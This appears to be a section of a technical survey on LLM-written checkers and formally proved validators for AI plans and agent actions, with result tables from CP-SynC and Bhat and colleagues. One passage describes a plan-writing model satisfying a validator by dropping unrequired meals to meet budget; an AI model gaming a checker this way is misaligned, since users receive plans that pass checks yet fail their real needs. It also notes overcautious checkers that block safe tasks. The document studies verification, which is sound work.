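A model can write a checker in ordinary code instead of a formula. Song and Cohen (2026), in *CP-SynC*, tested how often such checkers reject correct answers. Five models read descriptions of 100 constraint problems, such as placing chess queens so that none attacks another, and wrote Python checkers without seeing a solution. Song and Cohen then ran the checkers on known correct solutions. Separately, each model read a correct formal version of each problem and judged whether it matched the description.

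| Model | Correct solutions rejected by its checkers | Correct formal versions rejected by its critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 25.3% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.0% | 72.0% |

For every model, the checkers made fewer false rejections than the critiques, but even the best model's checkers rejected about one correct solution in seven. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the checkers examined solutions and the critiques examined formal code. Song and Cohen also did not measure false acceptance. A checker that omits a rule would do well on their test because it has one fewer reason to reject a solution.

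The checkers gave no benefit when the workflow only revised its answers to satisfy them. Qwen3-Next solved 78.0% of the problems without them and 77.7% with them, and Gemini went from 64.3% to 63.7%. The results improved to 82.3% and 67.0% when further model calls examined the checkers for faults and chose among the candidate answers. But a language model then made the final choice again, so the workflow as a whole was not sound.

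Code has a practical advantage over asking a model to judge each plan afresh, because it applies the same test every time. A mistake in the code affects every plan of the relevant kind, but a developer can find it by running the checker on a few plans with known faults and then fix it permanently.

Bhat and colleagues go further and prove that the code matches a formal specification. A leading model (Claude Opus 4.7) reads a policy document, such as a telephone company's instructions for its support agent. It writes the specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, then a checker for each rule and a proof that the checker matches the specification. A person then only has to check that the specification matches the policy. When a check fails, the agent receives feedback. After five unsuccessful corrections, the system gives no answer.

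The test used 114 telecom support tasks, in which Qwen3-30B could look up records and change a customer's account. The score reflects both the outcome and the actions taken, averaged over four runs:

| Checks in place | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1% |
| Also rules learned from the agent's past mistakes | 71.1% |
| Also the actions that each request requires | 87.7% |

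These checkers were Python code that people had validated by hand. The version with Lean proofs scored 83.8%, so the proofs did not produce better results than careful human review, though they reduced the amount of code people had to read.

The rules from the written policy added only ten points, while the later additions brought another 46. In one case, the policy allowed the agent to add "at most 2GB" of data, but the tasks required exactly 2GB. An agent that added 1GB would pass a perfect checker for the written rule and still fail the task. The later gains may partly reflect adjustment to this benchmark, since the extra rules were based on how agents had failed on it.

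Translating the agent's behaviour into facts was much easier than completing the rules. Bhat and colleagues found no extraction errors in 14,600 tool calls, and errors in 0.04% of the maze states. But tool calls already have a fixed format, and a free-text itinerary leaves more room for misreading.

In the hand check described earlier, from *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, the coded checker was exactly right on 95 of 100 itineraries for NATURAL PLAN requests, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

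The same paper shows that comparing a plan with a single reference answer can also be a wrong rule. NATURAL PLAN is supposed to have one correct itinerary per request, but the researchers found many itineraries that differed from the reference but still met all the constraints. An exact-match checker rejects all of these, however reliably it compares the text.

### What soundness leaves out

Soundness covers only the rules as written and the facts the validator received, so an accepted plan can still break a requirement missing from those rules. Suppose a user has ten requirements, plans meet each one 90% of the time, and failures are independent. A validator with rules for nine of them will accept only plans that satisfy all nine, but 10% of those plans will break the tenth. More rounds will not lower this share, because the validator does not check the tenth requirement.

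Feedback from a validator could even increase how often it accepts plans that the traveller would refuse. For example, if a trip is over budget and no rule requires meals, the plan's writer can bring the total down by leaving out dinner, and the validator will accept the plan.

Some rules are too vague to turn into exact code. In another test, Bhat and colleagues used a policy that told agents not to call tools before they had the necessary information. The checkers had to determine what counted as necessary and were overly cautious, so the agents became safer but completed fewer of the tasks they could have done safely. A soft rule in the Venice system avoids this rigidity, but it provides no guarantee because a language model judges it.

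The facts given to a validator can also be wrong. If a Blocksworld problem file puts yellow on orange when yellow is on red, VAL will accept a plan whose first action is impossible. A trip plan can likewise rely on an old price or a hotel that has since sold out. Rerunning the validator on the old data would return the same verdict, but checking current prices and availability just before booking would catch both errors.
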